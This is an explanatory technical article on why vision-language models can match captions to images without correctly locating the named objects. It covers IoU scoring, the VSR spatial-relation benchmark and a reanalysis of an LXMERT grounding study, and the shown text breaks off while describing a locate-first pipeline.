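# Correct image-caption matching without correct object localisation in vision-language models, and how to measure the gap

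## Matching a caption and locating its objects

Vision-language models are AI systems that take an image and a text together and score, classify or write text about them. One of their basic tasks is image-text matching, which means deciding whether a caption is true of an image. A person who accepts the caption "The cat is behind the laptop" for a photograph of a desk can normally also point to the cat and the laptop. For a model, judging the caption and locating the two objects are separate tasks. The second is called localisation, which means showing where a named object is with a box, a point, a mask or a heat map.

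A model can match a caption to the correct image but locate the objects incorrectly, for several possible reasons. It may have guessed, or exploited a regularity in the test that has little to do with the objects or their arrangement. It may represent the layout accurately enough to match the caption but not to produce a tight box. The researchers' method of extracting the location may also be at fault. Knowing which part of the model produces the match decision helps distinguish these explanations.

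### Where the match decision comes from

A cross-encoder mixes image and text inside one network before it produces a score. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) is an early example. A separate object detector first picks out 36 regions of the image. For each region, it supplies the coordinates of the box and 2,048 numbers that summarise the region's appearance. LXMERT projects the coordinates and the appearance numbers separately, then averages the two results. The caption's words are also represented as vectors, and attention layers pass information between words and regions in both directions. An extra token that corresponds to no word is placed before the caption, and its vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image-text pair. *X-LXMERT* (2020), a later extension of the model, describes the original matching classifier as taking this vector as its input. Vo (2026), in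 *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the usual formula for such a classifier: p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the summary vector, w and b are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

LXMERT takes box coordinates as input, but its matching step doesn't output any, and the training for that step doesn't require them. Tan and Bansal replaced half of the sentences with sentences from other images and trained the classifier to detect the mismatches. A sentence from another image will mostly name different objects, so the classifier can often succeed just by checking whether the image contains the objects named, such as a cat and a laptop. *Probing the Role of Positional Information in Vision-Language Models* (2023) points out that all of LXMERT's pre-training tasks target the appearance, class and attributes of objects, and none targets their position. Tan and Bansal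 do call the coordinates necessary as input for one task, in which the model must fill in a region whose appearance has been blanked out.

CLIP is a dual encoder, which processes image and text separately until the final comparison. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder outputs a single vector. The match score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a measure of how nearly they point the same way, multiplied by a learned scale factor. Each training step takes N image-text pairs and scores all N × N combinations. Training raises the scores of the N real pairs and lowers those of the N² − N wrong ones. With the paper's batch size of 32,768, each step has over a billion wrong pairings, and most of them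 presumably differ from the right ones in subject matter rather than in how the objects are arranged.

The image vector may well retain some information about where the cat is, but the comparison does not require it, and CLIP does not output boxes. Researchers who want a location from CLIP have to reconstruct one, for instance as a heat map of the image areas that raised the score. CLIP also outputs a score rather than a yes or no, so a test must either set a threshold or offer several captions and take the one with the highest score.

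Generative models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-VL series and Google's Gemini, answer in text. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) from those vectors and the text so far. When asked whether the caption is true, the model gives its decision as the token "yes" or "no".

The same mechanism can also write an object's location as text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists a prompt that asks the model to find every object matching a description and to "Report bbox coordinates in JSON format" (JSON is a plain-text data format). Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* says that Gemini gives a box as four numbers, for the top, left, bottom and right edges, on a scale from 0 to 1000. In Google's example, a request for the socks with a face in a photograph returns the box [6, 246, 386, 526] for one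 of the socks. But a generative model can write "yes" without writing a box, and if it writes both, the mechanism doesn't force them to agree.

### What counts as finding an object

The usual score for a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box shares with the correct box, divided by the area the two cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the correct box around the cat is 200 by 200 pixels, and the model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 150 × 200 = 30,000 pixels. The two boxes together cover 40,000 + 40,000 − 30,000 = 50,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the shift is 100 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33, although the model's box still covers half of the correct box.

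Whether the model "found" the cat then depends on a threshold. A box with an IoU of 0.6 passes at a threshold of 0.5, the most common choice, but fails at 0.7. In *BOP-Refer*, Hodan, Bhat and colleagues (2026) asked 17 current models to box household and industrial objects from descriptions such as "the biggest mug". They scored the boxes by average precision, which rewards boxes that pass the threshold and penalises missed objects and surplus boxes. The same boxes from Gemini 4 Carbon, the best of the models, scored 91.8% at a threshold of 0.50, 81.9% at 0.75 and 9.9% at 0.95.

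When two boxes don't overlap, their IoU is zero whether they are a few pixels apart or on opposite sides of the image. Hodan and colleagues raise this problem for three-dimensional boxes and add a distance measure to address it, but IoU has the same limitation in two dimensions.

A low IoU can also come from the way it is measured. Gemini's format puts the vertical coordinate first, while many other formats put the horizontal one first. If a scoring program reads Google's sock box in the wrong order, the misread box has an IoU of 0.10 with the correctly read one, so a perfect answer counts as a failure. Conventions about hidden parts matter too. Hodan and colleagues draw the correct box around the whole object, including any parts that other objects cover. If a laptop hides the lower half of a cat, a tight box around the visible half has an IoU of only 0.5 with the box around the whole cat.

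Localisation scores also depend on whether a model can write bounding boxes at all. In average precision over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 4.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5%. Hodan and colleagues infer that this skill got little attention in the earlier models. A bad box from one of those models is therefore weak evidence about what the model could perceive.

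In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often treat three different abilities as interchangeable. Precise localisation means recovering an object's boundaries, such as where a cat begins and ends. Coarse localisation means tying a named object to its rough position in the image. Relational judgement means working out how one object stands in relation to another. Judging "The cat is to the left of the laptop" takes only a coarse idea of both positions.

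Even two perfect boxes do not settle whether a cat is behind a laptop, because boxes mark areas of a flat picture and contain no depth. In tests by Hodan and colleagues, the boxes that three leading models drew missed the object entirely in only 1 to 2% of cases, but the same models' estimates of the objects' distance from the camera had median errors of 7 to 18%. Errors of that size need not reverse the order of the cat and the laptop, but they show that a model can be good at locating objects in an image and much worse at estimating how far away they are.

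### Four possible outcomes

If a test has both a correct label for each caption and correct locations for the objects, every item falls into one of four groups. The table shows these groups for two invented models, each tested on 200 captions whose objects are all in the picture. "Location right" means that both the cat and the laptop pass the chosen threshold.

| Match | Location | Model A | Model B |
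|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 90 | 90 |
| right | wrong | 60 | 60 |
| wrong | right | 10 | 30 |
| wrong | wrong | 40 | 20 |

One way to measure the gap from the table is to take the share of correct matches in which the location was wrong. Both models match 150 of 200 captions correctly and get the location wrong in 60 of those 150, so they have the same matching accuracy (75%) and the same gap (40%).

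The other reading compares how often the match is right when the location is right with how often it is right when the location is wrong. Model A matches 90 out of 100 correctly when the location is right and 60 out of 100 when it is wrong, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no question. Model B scores 75% either way, so its matches have no connection with its boxes, and its 40% gap only reflects its overall rate of localisation failure, 80 out of 200.

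The gap alone can mislead because it grows whenever the localisation readout gets worse, for whatever reason. A program that misreads every box would produce a gap of 100% even for a model that locates every object perfectly. A stricter IoU threshold also widens the gap, even though the model hasn't changed.

Comparing the accuracies guards against this, but the comparison can mislead because some pictures are harder than others. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Hodan and colleagues report an average precision of 77.7% when at least three quarters of the object is visible and 57.3% when less than half is. If a cat is mostly hidden, the model may also misjudge the caption. Model A's 30-point difference could therefore arise even if it did not use the locations to answer. Only an experiment that changes the image or the model's internal signals can show whether it did.

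Some tests lack the data needed to fill in the table. Visual Spatial Reasoning, a collection of relational captions labelled true or false, does not include object locations, so researchers had to get the location column from another source.

### Guessing, language priors and shortcuts

Some right matches are luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the standard correction for guessing:

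s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The formula gives 20% for k = 2 and Model A's 60% matching accuracy on the captions whose objects it located incorrectly. On this account, the model matched 20 of those 100 captions without guessing and guessed on the other 80, getting 40 of them right. Two thirds of its 60 correct matches on these captions would then be lucky guesses.

Liu and colleagues asked models four-option questions about the relation between two objects. LLaVA-1.5 answered 24.82% correctly with 7 billion parameters and 40.23% with 13 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL answered 96.11% correctly. Corrected for guessing, these scores are roughly 0, 20 and 95%. The smaller LLaVA matches relations no better than chance, so it makes no sense to ask how it does so without locating the objects.

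The correction assumes that all answers are equally likely, but often some captions or answers are likelier than others. A model can use this to guess from the text alone, and what it can guess this way is called a language prior. For example, "The cat is inside the laptop" is probably false, whatever the photograph shows. Tan and Bansal tested a text-only baseline on VQA, a large set of questions about images. It answered 66.8% of the yes/no questions correctly without seeing any image, compared with 88.2% for LXMERT. With a chance level of 50%, LXMERT's corrected score is 76%. Using the text-only 66.8% instead lowers the score to 64%, which is the fairer estimate of what the image contributed. The size of the prior depends on the test. On NLVR², where a system judges a sentence against a pair of photographs, the text-only baseline scored 51.1%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

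Relying on a language prior is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Other shortcuts use the image. One is to accept a caption if the picture contains everything it names. This rule works very well when the false captions come from other photographs, as they did in LXMERT's training, but it also accepts "The laptop is behind the cat" for any picture that contains a laptop and a cat. On a test where every caption names objects that are present and half the captions are false, it scores 50%.

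It is harder to say whether relying on a rough sense of layout is a shortcut, because that depends on the test. It would be a shortcut in a test of whether a model can outline objects. But a model needs only rough positions to tell which of two objects is on the left, so it can answer that question legitimately even if it draws poor boxes.

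## Visual Spatial Reasoning: a caption test without object locations

A test of relational matching needs false captions that name objects the picture contains. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) introduces a dataset, VSR, built on this principle. VSR pairs photographs with captions such as "The cat is behind the laptop", and the model has to classify each caption as true or false.

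### How annotators wrote the captions

The photographs come from COCO, a large collection in which people have outlined and named the objects. Liu, Emerson and Collier picked two concepts at random, such as cat and laptop, and drew two COCO images that each contained both. An annotator then completed the caption "The cat (is) ___ the laptop" with one of 71 relations, choosing a relation that made the caption true of one image and false of the other. Each caption therefore produced two items, one true and one false. The contrast between the images also discouraged annotators from using relations such as "near to", which fit too many pictures.

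At least three other people judged each item without seeing its label. Items stayed in the dataset if at least two thirds of these validators agreed with the original label. That left 10,972 of 12,809 items and 66 of the relations, such as "left of", "under", "touching" and "facing away from". Two more annotators labelled 500 of the remaining items and got 95.4% right on average, which serves as the human score.

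VSR has two splits. The random split has 7,680 items for training, 1,097 for development and 2,195 for testing. The zero-shot split divides the concepts into groups first, so that if dogs appear in the test captions, no training caption mentions a dog. Items that mix concepts from different groups are dropped, leaving 5,560, of which 616 are for testing. "Zero-shot" refers only to VSR's training set, and a model's earlier training may well have included dogs.

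### What the pairing rules out

Both images in a pair contain a cat and a laptop, so a model that accepts any caption whose objects are present gets only one of the two items right. A model that reads only the caption also gets only one right, because the two items have identical captions and opposite labels. A language prior therefore does no better than chance on complete pairs.

Some pairs are incomplete because validation removed single items and a random split can separate the two items in a pair. *CREG* (2026), a study of which image regions drive spatial answers, reports 1,181 true items in the test set, so always answering "true" would score about 54% on the random split.

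Scene type is a bigger problem. The two photographs differ in much besides the relation, and a model could learn, for instance, that "far from" tends to be true of outdoor scenes. Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre (2024), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models*, ran an experiment that shows how much such regularities might be worth. They gave BERT, a language model that takes no images, the caption and the names of the objects that a detector had found in the photograph. After training on VSR's random split, BERT answered 62.1% correctly. It had no positions at all, so it must have got its 12 points above chance from the wording of the captions and from what else was in the scene. The best of the original vision-language models, LXMERT, scored 70.1%. More than half of its margin over chance was therefore available without any positions, although LXMERT need not have used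 the same cues. (Azkune and colleagues used a release of VSR with 10,119 items, so the comparison is approximate.)

LXMERT's 70.1% on this two-way test becomes 40% after correcting for guessing. *Re-ranking Reasoning Context with Tree Search Makes Large Vision-Language Models Stronger* (2025) describes a multiple-choice version that hides the relation in a true caption and offers it alongside five others drawn at random. This lowers chance accuracy to 17% but loses VSR's best feature, which is that wrong relations are chosen to fit the same two objects in another photograph. Some of the random relations will therefore be implausible from the text alone. Others may be true of the picture, since a cat that is on a laptop is also touching it.

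### The original scores and position input

Liu, Emerson and Collier fine-tuned three cross-encoders on VSR and averaged the results of three runs of each. They tested CLIP without fine-tuning by checking whether the image was more similar to the caption or to its negation, such as "not ahead of" for "ahead of". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Random split | Zero-shot split |
|---|---|---|
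| Humans | 95.4 | not measured |
| LXMERT | 70.1 | 61.2 |
| ViLT | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| CLIP | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| VisualBERT | 55.2 | 51.0 |

*Visual Spatial Reasoning* attributes VisualBERT's low score to its lack of explicit position encoding. LXMERT takes box coordinates as input, and ViLT cuts the image into small patches and encodes the position of each one.

The explanation is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it because the three models also differ in size, pre-training and image features. VisualBERT was also trained with a learning rate five times lower than the others'. CLIP further complicates the explanation because it scored only 56.0%, even though image encoders of its type add a position code to every patch, as Herzig, Mendelson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs*. However,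 the lack of further training and the clumsy negated captions may have lowered CLIP's score.

A model can also contain position information that its match score doesn't use. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's ordinary match score chose the correct left/right caption 49.6% of the time on another dataset, no better than chance. Without changing the model, they then found the image patches that best matched each noun and compared the average positions of the two groups of patches. This recovered much of the left/right information that the score had missed.

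Azkune and colleagues tested position input more cleanly by comparing the same model, BERT, with and without object positions. They wrote each detected box as four numbers on a 32 × 32 grid before the object's name, as in "0 3 16 29 horse". When BERT was trained only on VSR, the positions did not help; it scored 61.6% with them and 62.1% without. They then generated a large set of training questions, such as "is man right of horse?", with answers computed from the boxes. After training on these and then on VSR, BERT scored 73.7% with positions and 61.8% without.

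So position input can add about 12 points, but only if the model has learned how numbers relate to words like "left", and VSR's training set was too small to teach BERT that. This supports a weaker form of the original inference, that position input helps but a model may not use it.

Experiments on generative models give different but compatible results on this point. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that shuffling the image vectors before they reached LLaVA-1.5's language model only slightly reduced performance on four other benchmarks. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that removing order information from the image encoder's output significantly reduced spatial accuracy, though not consistently for the model Pixtral. Both results can hold because each vector can still contain information about where its patch was, even after shuffling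 changes the order in which the language model receives the vectors.

### Proximity, orientation and points of view

Accuracy on proximity relations ("near", "close to" and "far from") was close to 75% on the random split but fell to chance on the zero-shot split for all the trained models. Liu, Emerson and Collier suggest that nearness depends on the things involved. For example, a person near an oven is much closer to it than a person near a train. On this account, the models had learned what counts as near for particular concepts and couldn't extend it to new ones. More examples would probably not have helped much, since zero-shot accuracy stopped improving much after about three quarters of the training data. The zero-shot test is small, however, so its score for any one type of relation is based on few items.

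On the random split, the models did worst on orientation relations, such as "facing" and "parallel to", averaging close to chance. Their performance on a relation had no visible correlation with how often it occurred in the data.

Left and right are hard to judge in VSR because they can be read from the viewer's position or from the direction an object faces. Liu, Emerson and Collier give the example of a potted plant that is to the left of a bench as the viewer sees it, but to the right based on the direction the bench faces. Annotators were told to mark a caption true if either reading made it true. "The potted plant is at the right side of the bench" therefore counts as true, but all three trained models got it wrong.

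Of 616 true left/right captions, 84% were true only from the viewer's point of view, 11% only from the object's, and 5% from both. A model that located every object perfectly and compared their horizontal positions would wrongly reject that 11%. First training ViLT to recognise which point of view a caption used raised its accuracy on left/right items from 54.2% to 59.2%.

Azkune and colleagues tried to answer VSR questions by applying simple geometric rules to detected boxes. The rules gave an answer for about a quarter of the test items, and 60.7% of those answers were correct. Some of the errors presumably came from wrong boxes and others from differences in point of view. BERT did much better with the same boxes, even on some relations that involve depth. Its accuracy on "behind" rose from 60% to 75% after the practice questions, which never mentioned depth. Azkune and colleagues suspect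 that BERT learned to use the typical sizes of objects. For example, if a bus has a smaller box than a bicycle, the bus is probably behind it.

### Scores since 2023

Later models could attempt VSR without training on it. Herzig and colleagues reported 56.5% for BLIP and 61.9% for BLIP-2 in 2023. *VoCoT* (2024) reports 68.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4V on a larger, 1,222-item release of the zero-shot test.

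In *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (July 2026) tested four open models on 1,249 VSR items covering nine common relations. They compared how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no", then repeated the test with "true" and "false". The models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results do not show what the strongest systems of 2026 can do. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The columns for true and false captions show results from the yes/no version.

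| Model | Yes/no | True captions | False captions | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.4 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 69.9 | 96.6 | 39.4 | 77.8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 64.5 | 94.5 | 30.1 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.7 | 98.1 | 13.6 | 62.9 |

Qwen's accuracy ranged from 72% on "behind" to 85% on "on", and it got 80 to 82% on left and right. The other three models mostly answered "yes". InternVL accepted 1,157 of the 1,249 captions, and about 654 of its 733 correct matches were on true captions, where answering "yes" every time would have been enough. A researcher who measured the gap using only the true captions would credit InternVL with 98% correct matches and might then try to explain how it matched captions without finding the objects. The wording of the answers also affects the ranking, since LLaVA overtakes Qwen when the options are "true" and "false".

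The same study also tested the models with no image and with a plain grey one. Calculated from the relative losses it reports, average accuracy without the photograph was about 46% for Qwen, 49% for LLaVA and 53% for the other two. Answering "yes" every time would score 53%, so the captions alone didn't help these models, which fits the way annotators built the pairs. BERT's 62.1% is consistent with this, because BERT had been trained on VSR and was also given a list of the objects in each photograph.

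On 16 to 21% of the items, depending on the model, the model answered correctly but favoured the correct answer no more strongly with the photograph than in the better of the two image-free versions. It may still have used the photograph on these items. Qwen, for example, tends towards "no" when it has no image, so a photograph may add little support to a correct "no". Liu, Qiu and colleagues also tested simple computer-drawn scenes with a written note that agreed with the picture. When they reversed the relation in the picture, 91% of the correct answers without extra image support became less strongly favoured, as they should, and 32% flipped.

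### Large objects and missing boxes

VSR's filters make its objects easier to find than those in many photographs. Liu, Emerson and Collier excluded images with more than one instance of either object named in the caption, so "the cat" can only mean one cat. They also required each object to cover at least 30,000 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 640 by 480 pixel photograph. Liu, Qiu and colleagues found that the boxes around the two objects, with some padding, together covered 75% of the image on average.

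Object size is a poor explanation for a model's failure to locate such large objects. But large objects also raise the IoU of loose boxes. A box around the whole image has an IoU of 0.5 with any object whose box fills half the image, so it passes the usual threshold.

Because VSR comes without boxes, accuracy on it doesn't measure whether a model could locate the cat or the laptop. COCO's annotations should in principle supply the boxes, since VSR's creators used them to choose the images. *CREG* matched the nouns in the captions to COCO's categories by a strict rule and found boxes for both objects in only 21% of the true items. Liu, Qiu and colleagues had boxes for 1,196 of their 1,249 items, which suggests that CREG's low figure came from its matching rule. They used the boxes to blank out parts of the image and did not ask the models to locate anything. *Towards Grounded Visual Spatial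 Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models* (2023) had already compared LXMERT's matches on VSR with an object detector's success at finding the things named in the captions.

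## LXMERT on VSR: right matches when the named objects were not detected

In *Towards Grounded Visual Spatial Reasoning in Multi-Modal Vision Language Models* (2023, revised 2024), Navid Rajabi and Jana Košecká tested LXMERT, then the best model on VSR. They checked whether the object detector that supplies its image regions had recognised the two objects named in each caption. On the zero-shot split, the detector had named neither object in 16% of the cases that LXMERT matched correctly. The detector also failed to name the objects in many of the cases that LXMERT got wrong. Comparing the two groups changes how to interpret the 16%, which on its own suggests that LXMERT judged how two objects were arranged without having found either one.

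### Using the detector's labels

The detector is a version of Faster R-CNN that Anderson, He and colleagues (2017) trained on 98,000 photographs with named objects for *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. A small network first proposes boxes that probably contain some object. The detector then computes visual features for each box and uses them to choose among 1,600 object names. LXMERT receives the box's coordinates and the features averaged over the box, which are 2,048 numbers, but not the object name.

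VSR captions have the same simple form, so Rajabi and Košecká could split "The cat is behind the laptop" into a subject, a relation and an object. They then looked for "cat" and "laptop" among the detector's labels for regions of the photograph, once with exact words and once allowing synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They sorted the test items by how many of the two nouns they found and by whether LXMERT had matched the caption correctly.

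LXMERT's answers come from further training on VSR, which was done in two ways. Training only a small classifier on LXMERT's summary vector, with the rest of the model frozen, gave 54.0% accuracy on the zero-shot split and 60.0% on the random split. Training the whole model gave 65.7% and 74.1%. The summary vector apparently contained little usable information about relations before the whole model was trained. This is unsurprising, since LXMERT could often succeed at its original matching task just by checking which objects were present. The label analysis uses the version in which the whole model was trained.

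The table shows the results for the zero-shot split. Each figure is a percentage of LXMERT's right answers or of its wrong answers.

| Nouns found | Right, exact word | Wrong, exact word | Right, synonym | Wrong, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27.08 | 29.48 | 30.41 | 34.26 |
| "One" | 72.91 | 70.51 | 55.41 | 54.98 |
| Neither | 16.25 | 11.95 | 14.16 | 10.75 |

In the exact-word results for right answers, the 72.91% in the row for "one" must cover every item without both labels, including those with neither, because "both" and "one" alone add up to 100%, and adding "neither" brings the total to 116%. Rajabi and Košecká describe the 72.91% as right answers for which the detector had named only one of the two objects, but that share is 72.91 − 16.25 = 56.66%. The synonym columns add up to 100% and do not have this problem.

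If an object counts as found only when its exact name is among the labels, the gap is 73%, because at least one named object was missing from the labels in 73% of the right matches. The figure for the wrong answers is similar, at 71%. Captions with neither object among the labels were somewhat more common among the right answers than among the wrong ones.

### Accuracy with and without the labels

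Testing whether missing labels hurt LXMERT requires knowing how often it was right when labels were missing, but the study reports how often labels were missing when it was right. Converting one to the other requires the number of items in each group, which the study does not give but which can be calculated.

The LXMERT percentages fit the first release of VSR, which Liu, Emerson and Collier described in the original version of their paper. Its zero-shot test has 731 items, and 480 right answers give the accuracy of 65.66%. The final release has 616 zero-shot test items, and no whole number of right answers out of 616 gives that accuracy. The other percentages also correspond to whole numbers of items in the first release. For instance, 27.08% of the 480 right answers is 130, and 29.48% of the 251 wrong ones is 74. The random split of the first release has 2,024 test items, and the figures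 for that split fit 1,500 right answers and 524 wrong ones.

Using the first release also helps explain why these accuracies are higher than LXMERT's final VSR scores of 61.2% and 70.1%. Liu, Emerson and Collier had reported 63.2% and 72.5% on the first release.

The next table uses the exact-word labels. Its counts and accuracies are calculations from the published percentages, not figures that Rajabi and Košecká report.

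| Split | Nouns found | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Both | 130 | 74 | 63.7% |
| Zero-shot | Exactly one | 272 | 147 | 64.9% |
| Zero-shot | Neither | 78 | 30 | 72.2% |
| Random | Both | 419 | 132 | 76.0% |
| Random | Exactly one | 797 | 284 | 73.7% |
| Random | Neither | 284 | 108 | 72.4% |

On the zero-shot split, LXMERT did 8.5 points better when the detector had labelled neither object than when it had labelled both. The groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +19 points, so this result does not show that missing labels help. On the random split, LXMERT instead did 3.6 points better when both labels were present, with an interval from about −2 to +9.

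Allowing synonyms makes little difference. On the zero-shot split, accuracy is then 62.9% when both labels were detected and 71.6% when neither was. On the random split, the figures are 76.8% and 71.4%. The random-split comparison comes closest to showing a benefit from detection, but its interval also includes zero, though only just.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the items as independent. The zero-shot test uses only about 30% of COCO's 80 object types, or roughly 24. If the detector never outputs the label "sofa", every caption about a sofa is missing at least one label, and a few such nouns could dominate the group in which both labels are missing. That group's accuracy would then depend partly on how easy the captions about those objects are.

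LXMERT therefore looks much like the invented Model B in the first section, which matched equally well whether or not it had located the objects. At least one label was missing for 527 of the 731 zero-shot items, or 72%. The gap of 73% is very close to the 72% expected if the labels were unrelated to LXMERT's answers. There may still be a modest connection, especially on the random split, but the data are too few to establish one.

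### How much guessing can explain

The standard correction for guessing reduces LXMERT's zero-shot accuracy to (0.6566 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.31. The correction treats 229 of the 731 items as answered without guessing and the other 502 as guesses, 251 of them right. Just over half of LXMERT's 480 right answers would then be luck. On the random split, the corrected accuracy is 0.48, and about a third of the right answers would be luck.

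A single correct match when the detector labelled neither object is therefore weak evidence of anything, because LXMERT would accept a true caption half the time if it were guessing at random.

But luck cannot explain all of these right answers. LXMERT correctly answered 78 of the 108 zero-shot items where neither label was right, while guessing would give about 54. Guessing would do that well less than once in 100,000 attempts. If all 30 wrong answers were unlucky guesses, about 30 of the right answers were lucky ones, which leaves about 48 unexplained. On the random split, the same calculation leaves 176 of the 284 right answers unexplained.

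The correction assumes that each of LXMERT's answers is either reliably correct or a random guess with even odds. But LXMERT could also use regularities in the scenes, as BERT must have done when it had no object positions. Some of the 48 answers could come from such shortcuts, and others from LXMERT recognising the objects correctly, which the label check does not test.

### A missing label is not a missing object

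The 2,048 numbers for a region contain much more information than the single label the detector derives from them. If the detector labels a cat "animal", the region's numbers may still resemble those of other cats. Tan and Bansal trained LXMERT on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs, which gave it many chances to learn what sort of region goes with the word "cat". They also used the detector's labels in training, by having LXMERT predict the labels of regions whose 2,048 numbers they had blanked out. The labels therefore influenced what LXMERT learned, but they are not part of its input when it judges a caption.

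Rajabi and Košecká acknowledge part of this problem. They write that the percentages are "not directly indicative" of the model's ability to connect words with region features, but still infer that the correlation is weak.

The checks can also miss a detected object because its label differs from the caption's noun. The nouns in VSR's captions come from COCO's 80 object types, while the detector learned its 1,600 names from Visual Genome, another photo collection. Anderson and colleagues did not merge overlapping names, so "person", "man" and "guy" are separate labels, as are "tree" and "trees". If the detector labels someone "man", the exact-word check finds no "person". The synonym check may miss the match too, because "man" is a narrower term than "person", not a synonym. This could affect many items, since "person" is one of the most common nouns in VSR. Two-word nouns such as "dining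 table" pose a similar problem if the detector labels the object "table".

The detection rates suggest that naming accounts for many of the failures. The detector named only 57% of the objects in the zero-shot test by the exact-word check. Yet VSR's objects are all large, and a detector that keeps 36 regions per photograph, many of them overlapping, is unlikely to have left so many without a region. It may well have boxed them and labelled them as something else.

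The check can also count an object as detected when it was not. It looks for the word "cat" in the list of labels without checking what is in the box, so a cushion labelled "cat" would count as a successful detection. Rajabi and Košecká had no boxes in VSR to compare with the detector's, but comparing the 36 regions with COCO's boxes, ignoring the detector's labels, would have shown more directly whether LXMERT had received a region for each object.

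Even that comparison would concern what LXMERT received, not where it places an object. Researchers can question a generative model directly. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two separate prompts for the same image. One asks the model to list all the objects in it, using only COCO's names, and the other asks for the box around a particular object. Using COCO's names removes most of the vocabulary problem, and separating the prompts distinguishes a model that does not recognise an object from one that recognises it but draws a bad box. LXMERT writes no text and has no output for a requested box, so this method would not work on it without further training.

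### Four relevancy maps

Rajabi and Košecká also estimated how much each image region contributed to LXMERT's output through its attention layers. They used a method from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021).

Each attention layer has several heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. A head's weights A record how strongly each word or region draws on each of the others. High attention to a region need not affect the answer, so Chefer and colleagues multiply every weight by the gradient ∇A, which measures how much the output score would change if that weight changed slightly. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

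Ā = mean over heads of (∇A × A)⁺

They then add up these contributions layer by layer. At the start, every word and every region is relevant only to itself, so the relevance of regions to words is zero. When words draw on regions, the method adds their contribution. It also tracks indirect routes, as when a word draws on a second word that has already drawn on a region. The result for LXMERT includes a table with one row per word and one column per region. The row for the extra token at the start of the caption shows which regions mattered to the match decision, because LXMERT's classifier takes that token's vector as input.

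Rajabi and Košecká show four VSR items that LXMERT matched correctly, and highlight the regions with the highest relevancy scores for the subject and for the object in each. In the first, the highlighted regions fit both nouns. In the second, they fit the potted plant but not the bus. In the third and fourth, they fit neither noun.

These maps come from LXMERT's own calculations, so they reflect what it does more closely than the detector's labels do. They show that a right match can occur even when the maps highlight the wrong regions. But four hand-picked items cannot show how often this happens, and there are no maps of wrong matches for comparison. Two or more of the four right answers could also be due to chance. If the last two were, their maps would be expected to highlight irrelevant regions.

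A heat map can also mislead when the model has found the object. LXMERT mixes information between image regions before and while it combines them with the caption, so the vector for a region of pavement may contain information about the bus beside it. Chefer and colleagues track this mixing, but their scores estimate each region's influence rather than where the model places the bus. *Q-GroundCAM* (Rajabi and Košecká, 2024) later scored heat maps numerically on larger sets of images.

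### Two claims that pull apart

Rajabi and Košecká use "noun grounding" to mean connecting a noun in the caption to the image region that shows the thing. From the labels and the maps, they conclude that a lack of noun grounding is a big factor in LXMERT's poor understanding of spatial relations. They also conclude that a model can successfully match an image and a caption without grounding the nouns, so matching scores are a misleading measure of what a model understands.

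The two claims could both be true. Poor grounding could make a model fail often, even if it still gets some answers right by luck or through shortcuts. But accuracy should then be clearly lower on the items without grounding. If the detector's labels are a fair measure of grounding, the table provides no good evidence of this. LXMERT scored 72% on both splits when neither label was present, and having both labels made no reliable difference.

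The problems with names suggest that the labels are a poor measure of grounding. If so, the table cannot support either claim. LXMERT may have connected both nouns to the correct regions in the items it answered correctly when the labels were missing. Both claims then depend on the maps, which show three examples of incomplete grounding for the second claim but no wrong matches for the first.

A narrower criticism of matching tests still holds. LXMERT's yes-or-no answer does not show whether it used the cat, the laptop, the type of room or nothing in particular. Rajabi and Košecká responded by building a system that must locate the objects before it assesses the relation between them.

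### Locating the objects first

They used GPV-1 to locate the objects. Gupta, Kamath and colleagues (2021) designed this model, described in *Towards General Purpose Vision Systems*, to return boxes as well as text. Given a request such as "Locate the chairs", GPV-1 proposes 100 boxes and scores each one's relevance by combining how likely it is to contain any object with how closely its contents relate to the request. Gupta and colleagues trained GPV-1 on COCO's images and boxes, so its vocabulary suits VSR's nouns far better than Faster R-CNN's does.

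The system of Rajabi and Košecká works in these steps:

1. GPV-1 locates the subject and the object separately.
2. The coordinates of the two boxes, eight numbers in all, go into a small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 32 units.
3. The network scores nine relations: above, below, left of, right of, inside, outside, contains, near and far from.
4. A further step re-ranks the relations.

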